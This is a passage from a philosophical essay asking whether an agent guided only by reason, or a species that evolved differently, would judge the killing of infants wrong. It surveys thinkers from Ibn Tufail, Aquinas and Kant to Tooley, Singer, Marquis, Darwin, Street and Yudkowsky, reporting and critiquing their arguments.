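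## What reasoning alone yields

Locke believed that people could prove moral rules the way they prove theorems about triangles, but he never published a proof of the rule against killing children. An agent with only reason to go on would need such a proof, because it couldn't rely on feelings, social pressure or a contract. Philosophers have looked for such proofs since the Middle Ages, and some equally careful philosophers have concluded that parents may kill a newborn.

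### A child alone on an island

Ibn Tufail, a physician and philosopher in Muslim Spain, imagined in *Hayy Ibn Yaqzân* a boy who grows up on an island without human company and works out the nature of the world by himself. According to a reference entry, *Hayy ibn Yaqzan*, he wrote the tale between 1169 and 1182, and a Latin translation appeared in 1671.

Ibn Tufail gives two accounts of Hayy's origin. In one, he forms without parents in a mass of fermenting earth. In the other, his mother is a princess who has married in secret and fears her brother, the king. She suckles the baby, closes him in a small ark and sets him adrift. In that version Hayy is an exposed newborn, and he survives because a doe that has lost her fawn hears him crying.

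As an adult, Hayy concludes that a single perfect being made everything and that his own happiness lies in contemplating it. He also decides that he should not obstruct its work. The creator designed each plant and animal for an end, and eating it prevents it from reaching that end. Hayy would prefer to eat nothing, but then he would starve, which would destroy a nobler being than the ones he eats. So he eats the flesh of ripe fruit and makes sure the seeds land where they can grow. If he can't find fruit, he eats nuts or young greens, and failing those, eggs or an animal of the most plentiful kind. He also waters dry plants and frees animals from snares and thorns.

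This reasoning would forbid killing infants if Hayy applied it to them. A newborn is far from fulfilling its end, and it has the same nature as Hayy, so he could not excuse killing it as the sacrifice of a lesser creature. But he meets no other human until he is about fifty, so the question never comes up.

Hayy's rules have authority over him. When he tastes unfamiliar food out of politeness to a visitor, Asâl, he regrets breaking a promise he had made only to himself. After Asâl tells him about human society, Hayy also concludes that nobody should eat more than they need to stay alive. The moralization problem hardly arises for him, because his reasons were never specific to himself and apply to other people as soon as he learns that they exist. An inclination to care for one's own child does not extend to others in this way.

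Hayy's reasoning also leads him away from compassion. He comes to think that caring for animals and plants ties him to his body, so he stops and sits in his cave with his eyes shut, sometimes for days. He also believes that creatures without reason, "whether they be of human shape or no", feel no loss after death, since they never knew the creator and can't miss him. Ibn Tufail doesn't apply this to infants, but it might cover newborns, who have not yet reasoned about anything.

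When Asâl describes the religion of his own island, Hayy accepts its prayers, fasting and alms on the authority of the prophet who taught them. But he thinks its laws about trade and theft are unnecessary, since people who understood the truth would not care about wealth. He travels to the island to explain this, but the people there resent it. He decides that most people can't live by reasoning and urges them to keep their religious law. Even Ibn Tufail, who thought unaided reason could reach God, had most people take their rules for living together from revelation.

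### Whether reason knows wrongs before revelation

Muslim theologians long disagreed about how much people could know about right and wrong before a prophet came. The Mu'tazilites, a school that began in eighth-century Iraq, held that some acts are wrong in themselves and that people can recognise this by reason. Abd al-Jabbar (d. 1025), a leading Mu'tazilite, said that every sane adult knows it is wrong to inflict undeserved harm that brings no greater benefit and prevents no greater harm. If he was right, a father in pagan Arabia who buried his newborn daughter alive could have known that he was wronging her.

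The rival Ash'arite school held that an act is wrong because God forbids it, so the father had no obligation until revelation reached him. The Ash'arite theologian al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, tried to explain why people still think they know by reason that some acts are wrong. He said that they call an act bad when it frustrates their purposes, that from childhood they hear others condemn it, and that they overlook the rare cases in which it would be right. He compared them to a man who was bitten by a snake and now recoils from a speckled rope.

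The philosopher Avicenna proposed a test for separating reason from upbringing. He asked his readers to imagine coming into existence as adults with full powers of reasoning, without ever having heard an opinion or lived among other people. He argued that they would be unable to doubt that a whole is greater than its part, but could doubt that lying is wrong. He concluded that moral beliefs like this one come from education, from feelings such as pity and shame, or from the needs of social life.

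Avicenna's test imagines almost exactly the uninformed agent, and his result is plausible. But we can doubt a theorem until we have seen the proof, and he accepted that moral beliefs might be true and need proving. His test is therefore evidence that the prohibition on killing infants is not self-evident, but it doesn't show whether anyone can derive it. Abd al-Jabbar's principle doesn't settle this either, because parents in a famine could say that killing one child prevented the greater harm of losing two.

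### Aquinas and the inclination to rear children

The Italian theologian Thomas Aquinas argued in his *Summa Theologiae*, which he worked on from about 1265 to 1273, that reason could discover moral precepts by considering what human beings are naturally inclined to do. In his view, they tend to preserve themselves, like everything else that exists, and to mate and rear their young, like other animals. Only human beings are inclined to seek the truth about God and to live in a society governed by reason.

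1. We should pursue what is good and avoid what is evil.
2. The things towards which human beings naturally incline are good.
3. Human beings naturally incline towards rearing their offspring.
4. So parents should rear their offspring, and a parent who kills one acts against something good.

If "incline" refers to what people feel, step 3 is true only in some circumstances. A hungry mother alone with her newborn may feel very little inclination to rear it. Step 2 is also doubtful, because people are naturally inclined to favour their own children over a stepchild too.

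Aquinas's defenders reply that by a natural inclination he meant the direction in which a thing develops when it flourishes, not a felt urge. On this reading, rearing children is part of human flourishing even for a woman who feels nothing on the day of the birth. This saves step 3, but the reasoner must now believe that humans have a proper way of flourishing. Aquinas and Hayy both believed this because they thought a creator had given each kind of thing its purpose. An agent that explained parental care by natural selection would find only that some behaviours had left more descendants than others, and that these sometimes included giving up a newborn.

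The conclusion also concerns only a parent's own offspring. Aquinas had to use a different argument to explain why nobody may kill anyone else's child. In his discussion of murder, he says that we should love the nature God has made in every human being, even a sinner, and that killing destroys it. This would protect every infant from everyone, including infants nobody wants. But the argument no longer relies on the inclination to rear children, and an agent that doubted God's existence would need another reason to love human nature in everyone.

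Aquinas thought a whole people could get a moral question wrong. He cited Julius Caesar's report that the Germans saw nothing wrong with robbery, and he blamed such mistakes on bad habits and corrupt customs. The exposure of infants in Greece and Rome therefore doesn't count against his theory. But if whole nations can miss a precept they could have reached by reasoning, we can't be confident that an untaught society would find it.

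### Kant and the universal law

Immanuel Kant wanted a test that would work for any rational being, whatever its inclinations. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he wrote that we should act only on a maxim, or personal policy, that we could will to be a universal law. A man who borrows money by falsely promising to repay it fails the test. If everybody did this when they needed money, nobody would believe such promises, and his policy would no longer get him a loan.

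Suppose a mother's policy is to kill a newborn whenever raising it would be a burden. If everyone did this, she could still kill the newborn and be relieved of the burden. Unlike a false promise, killing does not depend on other people's trust. In 1985, the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard discussed a similar policy of getting some sleep by killing babies who cry more than average at night. She conceded that Kant's test has more trouble with violent acts like this than with false promises.

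Kant also asks whether a person could want a world where everyone followed the policy. He argues that nobody could want a world where people never helped one another, because everyone might need help some day. But a mother could want a world where parents kill burdensome newborns, because she will never be a newborn again. Her policy therefore passes the test, unless she must also choose for the infant she once was.

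In 1975 the English philosopher R. M. Hare proposed that we should do to others what we are glad people did to us. Most of us are glad that nobody killed us as infants. An agent who enjoyed its life and accepted this principle would therefore have a reason to spare any infant likely to enjoy its own. But we are also glad that our parents conceived us, so Hare accepted that the principle gives people some reason to have more children, although other considerations can outweigh it.

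Another formula of Kant's gives infants better protection. It requires us to treat humanity, by which he means rational nature, as an end and never merely as a means. A newborn can't reason yet, but in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) Kant assumes that children are persons from birth. He argues that parents brought the child into the world without its consent, so they owe it care and may not destroy it as if it were an object they had made. This argument applies mainly to parents.

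Later in the same book, Kant discusses unmarried mothers who killed their babies to escape disgrace. According to the passage, marriage is the law, so a child conceived outside marriage is born outside the law. It has crept into the commonwealth like smuggled goods, and the commonwealth can ignore its destruction. Scholars disagree about whether Kant endorsed this reasoning or was only explaining why courts hesitated to execute the mothers. He did think the killing deserved punishment. Even on the kinder reading, he took seriously an argument that denies infants the law's protection because of what their parents did. An ancient Athenian would have recognised the idea that a baby must first be admitted to the community.

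### Tooley's argument

By the 1970s some philosophers had begun to argue that reason does not support the prohibition on killing infants at all. In *Abortion and Infanticide*, Tooley (1972) observed that colleagues often rejected infanticide without argument, much as earlier generations had reacted to masturbation. He suspected the prohibition was a taboo, and tried to show this by asking what a being must be like to have a right to life.

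1. To say that someone has a right to something is roughly to say that they are conscious, that they can desire it, and that if they do desire it, others have an obligation not to deprive them of it.
2. The right to life is a right to continue existing as a subject of experiences.
3. Nobody can desire something without having the concepts needed to understand it.
4. So a being has a right to life only if it has the concept of a self that continues through time, and believes that it is one.
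5. A newborn has no such concept.
6. So a newborn has no right to life, and killing it soon after birth is permissible unless there is some other serious objection.

Tooley supports step 2 by imagining an operation that wipes an adult's brain and gives it new memories, beliefs and personality traits. The body is still alive, yet we would say the operation had violated someone's right to life. So the right must protect the continuing subject rather than the organism.

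Step 1 is the most doubtful. A sleeping man isn't desiring anything, and a man in a temporary depression may wish he were dead, but it would be wrong to kill either. Tooley therefore revises the step to include what a person would desire if he were awake, emotionally balanced and free of indoctrination. He still requires the person to have the concepts involved, which a newborn does not. But when he considers a young child who has inherited an estate, he has to say that the child has no right to it yet and will acquire one when he grows up. Many people would say that the child owns the estate now and that a thief who emptied it would wrong him.

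The argument still gives infants some protection. Tooley points out that a creature can want a pain to stop without having any idea of itself as lasting over time. He thinks a newborn kitten can therefore have a right not to be tortured even though it has no right to life. The same would hold for a human newborn. People who followed this rule could not leave a baby to die slowly in the cold, but they could give it a lethal injection.

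Step 5 is a factual claim that is probably true of newborns, but it may stay true of children for a long time. Rodger and colleagues mention research in which children did not commonly recognise themselves in a mirror until 18 to 24 months. In one study of children aged 18 to 20 months, more than half of those from Germany, Greece and Costa Rica passed this test but only 4% of those from Cameroon did, so the test may partly measure familiarity with the task. Children do not seem to see themselves as lasting through time until age three or four. Tooley suggested allowing infanticide for a limited period, such as a week, which could later be changed in light of psychologists' findings. If his principle and these findings are right, the period could last for years, longer than almost any known society has allowed.

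### Kittens and potential persons

A newborn will normally come to have a concept of itself, and many people think this is why killing it is wrong. Tooley answers with a thought experiment about a chemical that makes a kitten grow up with a mind like an adult human's. He argues that such a cat would have a right to life once it could think and talk, but that it would not be seriously wrong to withhold the chemical from an ordinary kitten and kill it instead.

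Tooley then argues that if we may decline to start a process, we may also stop it before it has produced anything that matters, provided our motives are the same and neither choice takes much effort. So if someone injects a kitten by accident, we may kill it before its mind has developed. The injected kitten has the same potential as a human baby, so he concludes that this potential can't give the baby a right to life.

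The principle about starting and stopping applies only if nothing in the process matters morally except the final outcome. Someone who thinks a developing kitten already matters will say that this condition fails once the injection has taken effect. On their view, stopping the process then would have a victim, but declining to start it would not, because no kitten yet has that potential. Tooley's example makes this view look strange but doesn't refute it.

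Peter Singer objected that Prince Charles, while Elizabeth II was still on the throne, was a potential king but did not yet have the rights of a king. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks potential always brings the corresponding rights. But an heir does have some claims because of what he will become, and the same might be true of an infant.

### Singer, Kuhse, Giubilini and Minerva

Singer reached similar conclusions about infants from utilitarianism, the view that acts should be judged by their effects on everyone's well-being or preferences. In *Should the Baby Live?* (1985), he and Helga Kuhse argued that parents and doctors should sometimes be free to end the life of a severely disabled newborn. They suggested that a child might acquire the same right to life as other people only 28 days after birth. They still considered killing a baby whose parents love it a terrible wrong to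 the parents.

In *Practical Ethics* (1979), Singer had also argued that infants are in a sense replaceable. In his example, a couple has a baby with haemophilia and will have another child only if this one dies. He thought that if the second child would probably have a happier life, killing the first would increase total happiness, as long as nobody else was worse off. Disabled critics, including the American lawyer Harriet McBryde Johnson, answered that able-bodied people are bad at judging how good disabled lives are. Even an agent that accepted Singer's principle would have to predict correctly how good each life would be, and the infants, who would be best placed to correct its mistakes, could not speak for themselves until years later.

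In 2012 Alberto Giubilini and Francesca Minerva argued in a medical ethics journal that killing a newborn, which they called "after-birth abortion", should be permissible wherever abortion is, even if the baby is healthy. They counted someone as a person only if she can value her own existence enough that losing it would harm her. A newborn can't do this, so they considered it a potential person whose interests can't outweigh those of actual people. They argued that adoption doesn't always make killing unnecessary, because a mother might suffer more from giving her child away than from its death.

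This is far more permissive than the rule contractors might adopt, which protected any infant someone else was willing to raise. It is also more permissive than the customs of many peoples who practised infanticide, since they usually gave particular reasons, such as famine or a deformity. The article brought its authors death threats. They replied that they had been following an argument for an academic audience, not proposing a law.

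### What an infant loses by dying

The American philosopher Don Marquis set out a rival account in *Why Abortion Is Immoral* (1989). He argued that killing an ordinary adult is wrong because it deprives the victim of all the experiences, projects and enjoyments that the rest of their life would have contained. An infant who is killed loses a future of that kind too, whether or not it can imagine one. Marquis regarded it as an advantage of his theory that it easily explains why killing babies is wrong.

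The theory protects an unwanted infant as fully as a wanted one, and it binds parents as well as strangers. It protects fetuses for the same reason, as Marquis intended. Critics have asked whether it also condemns contraception. Marquis answered that before conception no particular individual loses anything. The theory protects a newborn much less if its life would be short and painful, because such an infant may have no valuable future to lose.

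McMahan's position is between Tooley's and Marquis's. As Rodger and colleagues explain it, he thinks the badness of a death depends both on how much good the future would have contained and on how closely the victim's mind is connected to that of the later self who would have enjoyed it. A baby will remember nothing of its first weeks and has no plans for its later self to carry out, so its interest in living is real but weak.

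| Case | Tooley | McMahan | Marquis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy newborn whom nobody wants | No right to life | Weak interest in living, which others' interests can outweigh | Wrong to kill |
| Newborn who faces only a short, painful life | No right to life, but may have a right not to suffer torture | Little or no interest in living | May have no valuable future to lose |
| Ordinary adult | Right to life | Right to life | Wrong to kill |

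Other philosophers defend infants by appealing to kinship. Bernard Williams argued that we don't need any further justification for caring specially about our fellow human beings. An infant has human parents and belongs with us, whatever its abilities. Tooley thought species could not matter in itself, since it would clearly be wrong to kill an intelligent Martian. But a person can owe something to Martians because they think and still owe something extra to members of their own family.

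Kinship might be reason enough for a human with no inherited morality to spare a baby, but it would give a nonhuman reasoner no reason to do so. People who appeal to kinship also have to decide when a newborn becomes part of the family. The Athenians did this with a ceremony at the hearth.

### Unwelcome implications and the line at birth

Accepting infanticide once seemed absurd enough to refute theories like Tooley's and Singer's. Rodger and colleagues note that so many philosophers now accept it that critics need worse examples. Besides organ harvesting and live experiments, they point to discrimination. If a newborn has no right to life, it is hard to see how parents who kill only their daughters wrong those daughters. Tooley could object that the practice harms women in general, but not that it wrongs the girls who are killed.

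McMahan concluded that his own theory could permit killing an orphaned newborn for its organs to save other children, and he admitted to "significant misgivings and considerable unease". Singer opposes the practice because he thinks it conflicts with the attitude of care that people should have towards infants. That may be a good reason to forbid the practice, but, much like Carruthers's argument about sympathy, the reason depends on how the killing would affect adults' attitudes.

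Several philosophers who deny that newborns have a right to life still want a rule against killing them. Rodger and colleagues cite Joel Feinberg, who thought infanticide normally wrong for practical reasons. Mary Anne Warren pointed out that other people value infants and often want to adopt them. She later argued that birth matters because society can then protect the baby without forcing a woman to stay pregnant. Birth also gives the law a sharp boundary, whereas self-awareness develops gradually.

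These reasons could persuade an agent that felt no tenderness, if it wanted its society to run well. They support a rule that covers nearly every case it should, but the rule has exceptions where the reasons don't apply, for example when nobody wants to adopt the child and nobody else will ever learn of its death.

### Where the two sides part

Tooley and Marquis can agree on every fact about a newborn, including that it feels pain, has no idea of its own future, and will probably be glad to be alive if it lives. They disagree about whether a being can have a claim to something good before it is able to want it. Tooley's account of rights requires that ability, while Marquis asks only whether killing the being would deprive it of the good.

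It is hard to see how an agent with no inherited intuitions could choose between these premises. Each is consistent, and no experiment would show which is true. Philosophers test such principles against cases where they already feel sure of the answer. Tooley relies on our confidence that we may kill a kitten but not a sleeping man, and his critics rely on our horror at harvesting a baby's organs. Avicenna's newly created adult would have no such convictions. It could work out that Tooley's principle conflicts with the judgment that harvesting a baby's organs is wrong, but not which of the two to give up.

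A human raised without moral precepts would have a little more to reason from. She would probably want to go on living and regard an early death as a loss, which might make Marquis's theory attractive to her. To apply it to infants, she would also have to accept that what is bad for her is equally bad for others, and that this gives her a reason not to inflict it on them. The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought this impartiality was self-evident on careful reflection. But he could not show that a consistent egoist was irrational to reject it, and he considered this the deepest problem in ethics.

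An agent that could not decide whether killing infants is wrong might spare them as a precaution. This seems sensible if killing an infant may be gravely wrong and sparing it requires little sacrifice. But the possibility of doing wrong can only influence an agent that already cares about avoiding wrongs. Caution is also a less definite guide when food is short, because sparing the infant may then lead to another child's death.

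### Campolo's claim that informed reasoners converge

Michele Campolo, who writes about AI ethics, is more optimistic about what reasoning can do. In posts from between 2023 and 2026, Campolo argues that any conscious agent would act morally if it knew enough. The agent would learn from its own experience what it is like to feel good or bad, and would learn that others have similar experiences. It would then come to see severe suffering as important no matter who suffers.

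Campolo supports this with a thought experiment in which you can press a button to prevent someone from suffering terribly. In one case the victim would be you, and in the other a stranger. You will feel no guilt, pity or pleasure whatever you choose, and nobody will reward or punish you. Campolo expects many readers to press the button for the stranger as well, and takes this to suggest that reasoning, not emotion, leads them to do so. But these readers have had a lifetime of moral teaching, and imagining that they will feel no guilt does not remove the beliefs it gave them.

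The argument also applies to an agent that thinks nothing matters. Such an agent loses nothing by acting morally if it is right, and a great deal may be at stake if it is wrong, so even a small chance that suffering matters should decide what it does. But an agent with no inherited beliefs might give an equally small chance to the idea that suffering is good, and the two possibilities would then cancel out. Campolo thinks the idea that suffering is bad deserves more credence, partly because religions and philosophies throughout history have treated it as bad. But that evidence comes from people who learned moral rules from one another, and an uninformed agent by definition has not been taught to trust it.

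In a later post, Campolo describes how an agent that starts with only a jumble of impulses might come to act on what it judges most worth doing. Campolo assumes, without arguing for it at length, that such agents agree about reducing suffering and promoting well-being. Campolo also admits that people will inevitably pass on some of their biases to any artificial agent through its design and training data, and that these biases will make the expected conclusion more likely. If an AI system came to care about suffering, that would therefore be poor evidence that it had done so by reasoning alone.

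But suppose Campolo is right and every well-informed reasoner would want to reduce suffering. Such a reasoner would condemn burying a baby alive or leaving it in the cold, and would object to any killing that left a mother or grandmother grieving. But a painless injection causes the infant no suffering, and if nobody wants the child, there may be nobody to grieve. In a famine, the injection might spare both the baby and its siblings weeks of hunger, and a reasoner whose only aim was to reduce suffering would then have to recommend it.

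Campolo's reasoners also want to promote well-being, so they have a reason to keep a healthy infant alive, since its life will probably contain a good deal of happiness. That reason disappears if the infant's death would lead its mother to have another, equally happy child she would not otherwise have had. To forbid the killing in that case, the reasoners would have to believe that the infant itself has a claim to its future, and they could agree completely about suffering and well-being without believing that.

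## What a differently evolved species would think right

Philosophers who test a principle about infants against their surest judgments are relying on judgments that natural selection may have helped shape. A species that evolved differently might feel just as sure of different ones. Charles Darwin described such a species in 1871, and philosophers still disagree about what follows from his example.

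### Darwin's hive-bees

In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin argued that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once it became about as intelligent as a human. Hunger and similar impulses are strong for a while and then fade, but the social instincts are always present. An animal that remembered giving in to a passing impulse would therefore feel dissatisfied, and Darwin thought this would lead it to feel that it ought to have acted differently. Once it had language, its companions could also tell it what they expected.

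This partly answers the moralization problem, because the group's opinion makes each animal's conduct a concern for the whole group. But it doesn't guarantee that the animal would share our morality. Worker honeybees kill their brothers, the drones, and Darwin believed that queens kill their fertile daughters. He wrote that if people were "reared under precisely the same conditions as hive-bees", unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. A worker who spared her brother out of momentary fondness would presumably feel guilty afterwards.

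The drones that workers kill are adults, so killing them isn't quite infanticide, but honeybees also kill their young. Workers eat most of the eggs that other workers lay, and when pollen runs short they eat the youngest larvae. Bees with the kind of conscience Darwin imagined might therefore think some infanticide a duty too.

### Cobbe, Sidgwick and Darwin's answer

Darwin sent an advance copy of the book to Frances Power Cobbe, an Irish writer and campaigner for women's rights, who attacked it in her essay "Darwinism in Morals". As Stone explains in *Frances Power Cobbe*, she accepted that species had evolved but not that moral judgment had. She also accepted that duties depend on circumstances, since nobody could have a duty to feed the hungry in a world where no one needed food. But she objected that on Darwin's view the principles themselves could have been reversed. Our moral sense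 would then be a "provincial prejudice" that better-informed people on Mars might laugh at. She wanted murder to be absolutely wrong, and thought only a law given by God could make it so.

Cobbe also argued that no such reversal had ever happened. Some peoples had killed infant girls for thousands of years because they found it useful, but, setting aside acts that religion demanded, she knew of none that had come to see it as a duty. The villagers near Calabar who drove out the mothers of twins seem to be a counterexample, unless their beliefs about twins count as religious.

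Emma Darwin passed on her husband's first reply in a letter to Cobbe on 14 April 1871. He thought that even among intelligent bees, the principle of acting for the good of the community would prevail. He repeated the point that day in a letter to the journalist John Morley.

Henry Sidgwick reviewed Cobbe's essays in 1872 and took Darwin's side on the main question. According to Stone, he argued that the bees would be following a principle we share, promoting the general welfare, in circumstances where it required different acts. But he added that a superior bee would surely look for "a milder solution" to overcrowding. Darwin answered in a note to his second edition that, judging by the habits of "many or most savages", human beings had solved the same problem partly by female infanticide. He therefore doubted that the bee's method would be any milder.

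Infanticide has fallen since contraception became widely available, which gives Sidgwick some support, because Darwin was thinking of peoples without reliable alternatives. But a bee would look for a milder solution only if it minded killing its brother. Sidgwick has given his superior bee some sympathy for the victim, which Darwin had not done.

Cobbe was not persuaded either. She thought that if educated bees could commit murder for the general welfare, then serving the general welfare is not always right. In *Agnostic Morality* (1883), twelve years after her essay, she wrote that she was more convinced than ever that Darwin's doctrine was deadly.

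### What Darwin's standard commits him to

Darwin judged conduct by the general good, which he defined as rearing the greatest number of individuals in full health and vigour, with all their faculties perfect, under the conditions in which they live. In *Methods of Ethics and the Descent of Man*, the philosopher Hallvard Lillehammer argues that this standard commits Darwin to more than he may have wanted.

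1. Conduct is right if it serves the good of the community.
2. The bees' killings serve the good of the hive, so they are right for bees. This is Darwin's answer to Cobbe.
3. Human societies have killed infant girls to solve the same problem. This is his answer to Sidgwick.
4. So unless these killings did not serve the good of the community, they were right too.

Darwin defined the general good as rearing the greatest number of healthy individuals with perfect faculties, but he didn't try to show that infanticide failed this standard. He could have argued that killing girls leaves fewer mothers in the next generation, and that the Rajput clans that killed their daughters weren't short of food. But the Tapirapé may well have raised more healthy children by killing some at birth, and if so, the killing was right by Darwin's standard. The standard also gives a community a reason to let disabled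 infants die. Elsewhere in The Descent of Man, Darwin called an instinct to destroy one's own offspring "perverted", so he probably didn't want this conclusion, but he would have needed a different standard to avoid it.

Sidgwick (1876), in *The Theory of Evolution in Its Application to Practice*, objected that on this standard high fertility could outweigh the finest moral and intellectual gifts. He said that a society must survive to live well, but that living well involves more than survival. He preferred to judge by the happiness of all sentient beings. His standard would give the drone's happiness some weight, but it would still permit killing him if the honey he would have eaten made the other bees happier.

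### The contingency challenge

Lillehammer calls the worry behind Cobbe's essay the contingency challenge. If we had evolved differently, we would have had different moral beliefs, even if the moral facts had been the same. Our beliefs may therefore lack the connection with the facts that they need for us to trust them. He distinguishes this from the inflexibility challenge, which is that we would have our moral beliefs even if they were mistaken. A thermometer can be unreliable in both ways. Its reading may change with the humidity while the temperature stays the same, or it may be stuck at 20 degrees whatever the temperature.

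Darwin's phrase "reared under precisely the same conditions" covers two kinds of change, one in the creatures' surroundings, such as the food supply or the number of predators, and one in the creatures themselves. A human mother who lets her newborn die in a famine so that its brother can live may value both children as we would, and she might gladly rear the next baby if the harvest is good. Creatures that felt no attachment to a newborn, and were ashamed when they spared one, might go on killing newborns however much food they had.

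Cobbe could accept the first case, because the same principle can require different acts in a famine. Only the second case threatens moral knowledge. Darwin's bees combine the two, since a species' surroundings shape its psychology over many generations.

Humans who lost only their moral teaching would still have a human psychology, so they would not come to think like Darwin's bees. The challenge matters more for a reasoner without human emotions, which may start from different convictions. It also matters for us when we assume that such a reasoner ought to reach our convictions.

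### Street's Darwinian dilemma

The philosopher Sharon Street gave the challenge its best-known modern form in "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006). Realists, in her sense, believe that some things are valuable and some acts are wrong regardless of what anyone thinks or feels about them.

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what human beings value. For example, people nearly everywhere think they have more reason to help their own children than to help strangers, and this attitude helped our ancestors leave descendants.
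2. The realist must say whether that influence had any connection with the independent truths about value.
3. Suppose it had none. Then it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our values were close to the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Reflection can't correct the course, because we can only test some of our values against others with the same history.
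4. Suppose instead that there was a connection. The realist then has to claim that our ancestors left more descendants because they could grasp truths about value. Street thinks biology offers a better explanation. People who felt they had reason to feed their children did feed them, and those children survived, whether or not the feeling was correct.
5. So realists must choose between scepticism and a poor scientific hypothesis, and Street recommends giving up realism.

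In one of her examples, she suggests that if we had evolved more like lions, men might often have felt that the situation called for killing another man's infants, and the mothers would not have held it against them.

Street thinks truths about value depend on the attitudes of those who do the valuing, so killing an infant can be wrong for people with attitudes like ours. But if the lion-like men still favoured killing infants after making all their values consistent, she could not say that they had overlooked a truth. On her view, an agent with no inherited morality could work out that killing infants is wrong only if it already had attitudes that supported that conclusion.

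Her first step is more convincing for parental love than for the full prohibition on killing infants. Selection seems to have made parents' care conditional, and it may sometimes have favoured giving up a newborn. The belief that nobody may kill even an unwanted baby goes well beyond such conditional care. Many people who hold it learned it from religious teaching, and some have defended it by argument. A debunker who has explained why mothers love their children would still have to show that these other sources are unreliable before dismissing the belief.

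### Joyce and the belief pill

Richard Joyce, in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), asks us to imagine discovering that somebody once slipped us a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. We should then stop trusting our belief that he lost until we find separate evidence for it, although the discovery doesn't show that he won.

Joyce thinks natural selection gave us a tendency to think in terms of right and wrong because it helped our ancestors cooperate and resist temptation, and that it would have helped them even if nothing had ever been right or wrong. By contrast, we can't explain why beliefs about simple arithmetic were useful without assuming that they were true. Someone who saw two lions enter a cave and one come out needed to know that one was still inside.

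Joyce's argument is closer to the inflexibility challenge, because he argues that we would have moral beliefs whether or not there were moral facts. But he also takes up the contingency challenge in Cobbe's form. Lillehammer reports that Joyce doesn't see why Darwin thought a moral sense shaped by the history of the British Empire would produce true opinions.

Joyce's argument works only if moral thinking is largely an adaptation, which psychologists dispute. If children instead learn it from other people, as Heyes suspects they may, then natural selection did not give us our moral beliefs. Joyce could try a similar argument about culture. But cultures also pass on knowledge that people have discovered, so he would have to show that moral teaching doesn't do this.

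### Whether evolved beliefs can still be true

Sidgwick had answered an early version of the challenge in his 1876 article. He argued that every moral principle anyone has held came from some process of development, so we can't judge whether a principle is true from the fact that it developed. If we distrusted the moral faculty for that reason alone, we would have to distrust all our other faculties. He added that people grasped higher mathematics long after they began to make moral judgments, yet nobody doubts mathematics because it came late.

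This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a belief must be false because it has a history. Lillehammer objects that it misses the contingency challenge, which concerns how easily our moral beliefs could have been very different. Beliefs about simple sums or nearby objects would probably be much the same in any creature that had to find its way around. Sidgwick later came close to accepting this when he wrote that discrediting a belief by its origin requires showing that such origins are more likely to produce false beliefs than true ones. Street and Joyce can be read as trying to show this.

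Another reply relies on reason, starting from Sidgwick's principle that everyone's good matters equally. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued in 2012 that natural selection would not have favoured this belief, because anyone who treated strangers' children exactly like their own would tend to leave fewer descendants. They concluded that people must have reached it by reasoning. Derek Parfit argued similarly in *On What Matters* (2011) that our ancestors benefited from wanting to avoid pain, but gained nothing more by believing they had a reason to avoid it, since they already wanted to.

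Parfit's point is weaker for norms. A woman who believes that others must not harm her baby, and says so, may change how they behave, so the belief could have been useful to her in addition to her love. Singer's defence of moral knowledge does little to support the prohibition on infanticide. He used the impartial principle to argue that parents may sometimes replace one newborn with another, and he thinks we should distrust moral reactions that we can explain by evolution, which could easily include the horror most people feel at infanticide.

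Lillehammer also doubts that Sidgwick's principle can settle the case of the bees. To apply it, we have to know what is good for a bee, and Darwin and Sidgwick disagreed even about what is good for people. The concepts we use to state the principle may also depend on our history.

Some realists accept that selection shaped our values but still think it has brought them close to the truth. The philosopher David Enoch argued in 2010 that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favoured values that helped our ancestors survive, so those values tend to favour something good, even though selection did not favour them because they were true. Critics object that Enoch assumes a truth about value in order to defend our knowledge of such truths. He can answer that we can't show our eyesight to be reliable without relying on observation either. But his account doesn't settle whether we or Darwin's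 bees are right about killing brothers, because the bees' values also help them survive.

Erik Wielenberg proposed in the same year that the mental abilities that let us believe we have rights also give us those rights, so anyone who can hold the belief is correct to hold it. This might show that adult humans and thinking bees have rights, but it doesn't show whether newborns do, because they can't yet form the belief.

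Lillehammer's own, more modest answer is that we should start from the moral beliefs we have, test them against one another and against everything we learn about their causes, and keep those that pass. He expects a rule against needless suffering to pass, and applies it to the bees. If they could stop the killing and still have a stable society, we could reasonably criticise them for the suffering they cause. If stopping would destroy them, we might have to withhold judgment.

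That is sensible advice for people who already have moral beliefs. An uninformed agent has none, so it can't use the method until it acquires some. A thoughtful bee could use the method, but it would start from the belief that it has a sacred duty to kill its brothers, and it might find that this fits well with its other beliefs.

### Aliens who eat their young

In a 2009 story by Eliezer Yudkowsky that opens with the chapter "The Baby-Eating Aliens", a human starship meets an intelligent species that eats most of its children, at an age when they can already think and suffer. The aliens' ancestors had far more young than they could feed, and their tribes punished parents who spared theirs. Eating children is now central to the aliens' idea of goodness. A species that can travel between stars could presumably limit its births in some other way, so Yudkowsky imagines a value that outlives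 the circumstances that produced it. Sidgwick, by contrast, expected his superior bee to give up such a value.

The story illustrates a view Yudkowsky had defended in essays around that time. He thinks that when humans say "right", they mean what human values would support after full reflection. The aliens' word refers to what their own values would support. On this view, the aliens are not mistaken about what is right, because they are asking a different question. Meeting them gives us no reason to doubt ourselves, and we can still say that it is wrong for them to eat their children.

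A human and an alien who argue about whether to rescue a particular child seem to disagree. Each uses a word to settle what to do, and it would be odd to tell them that they are discussing different subjects. In the 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised this problem for several theories that define moral words by what causes people to use them. Yudkowsky can reply that the human and the alien still want incompatible things, which is enough for a conflict.

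He also has to assume that human values would converge on reflection. If Hilarion and a modern parent still disagreed about unwanted newborns after thinking as well as they could, the word "right" might not have a single meaning even among humans. Those who believe that well-informed reasoners converge will go further and deny that the aliens could keep their values, but they would need to say which argument would change an alien's mind.

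### If morality commanded the killing

Yudkowsky also once suggested a deliberately horrible question for job interviews: "Would you kill babies if it was inherently the right thing to do?" Applicants who answered no would be asked when else they would refuse to do the right thing. Those who answered yes would be asked how right it would have to be, and for how many babies.

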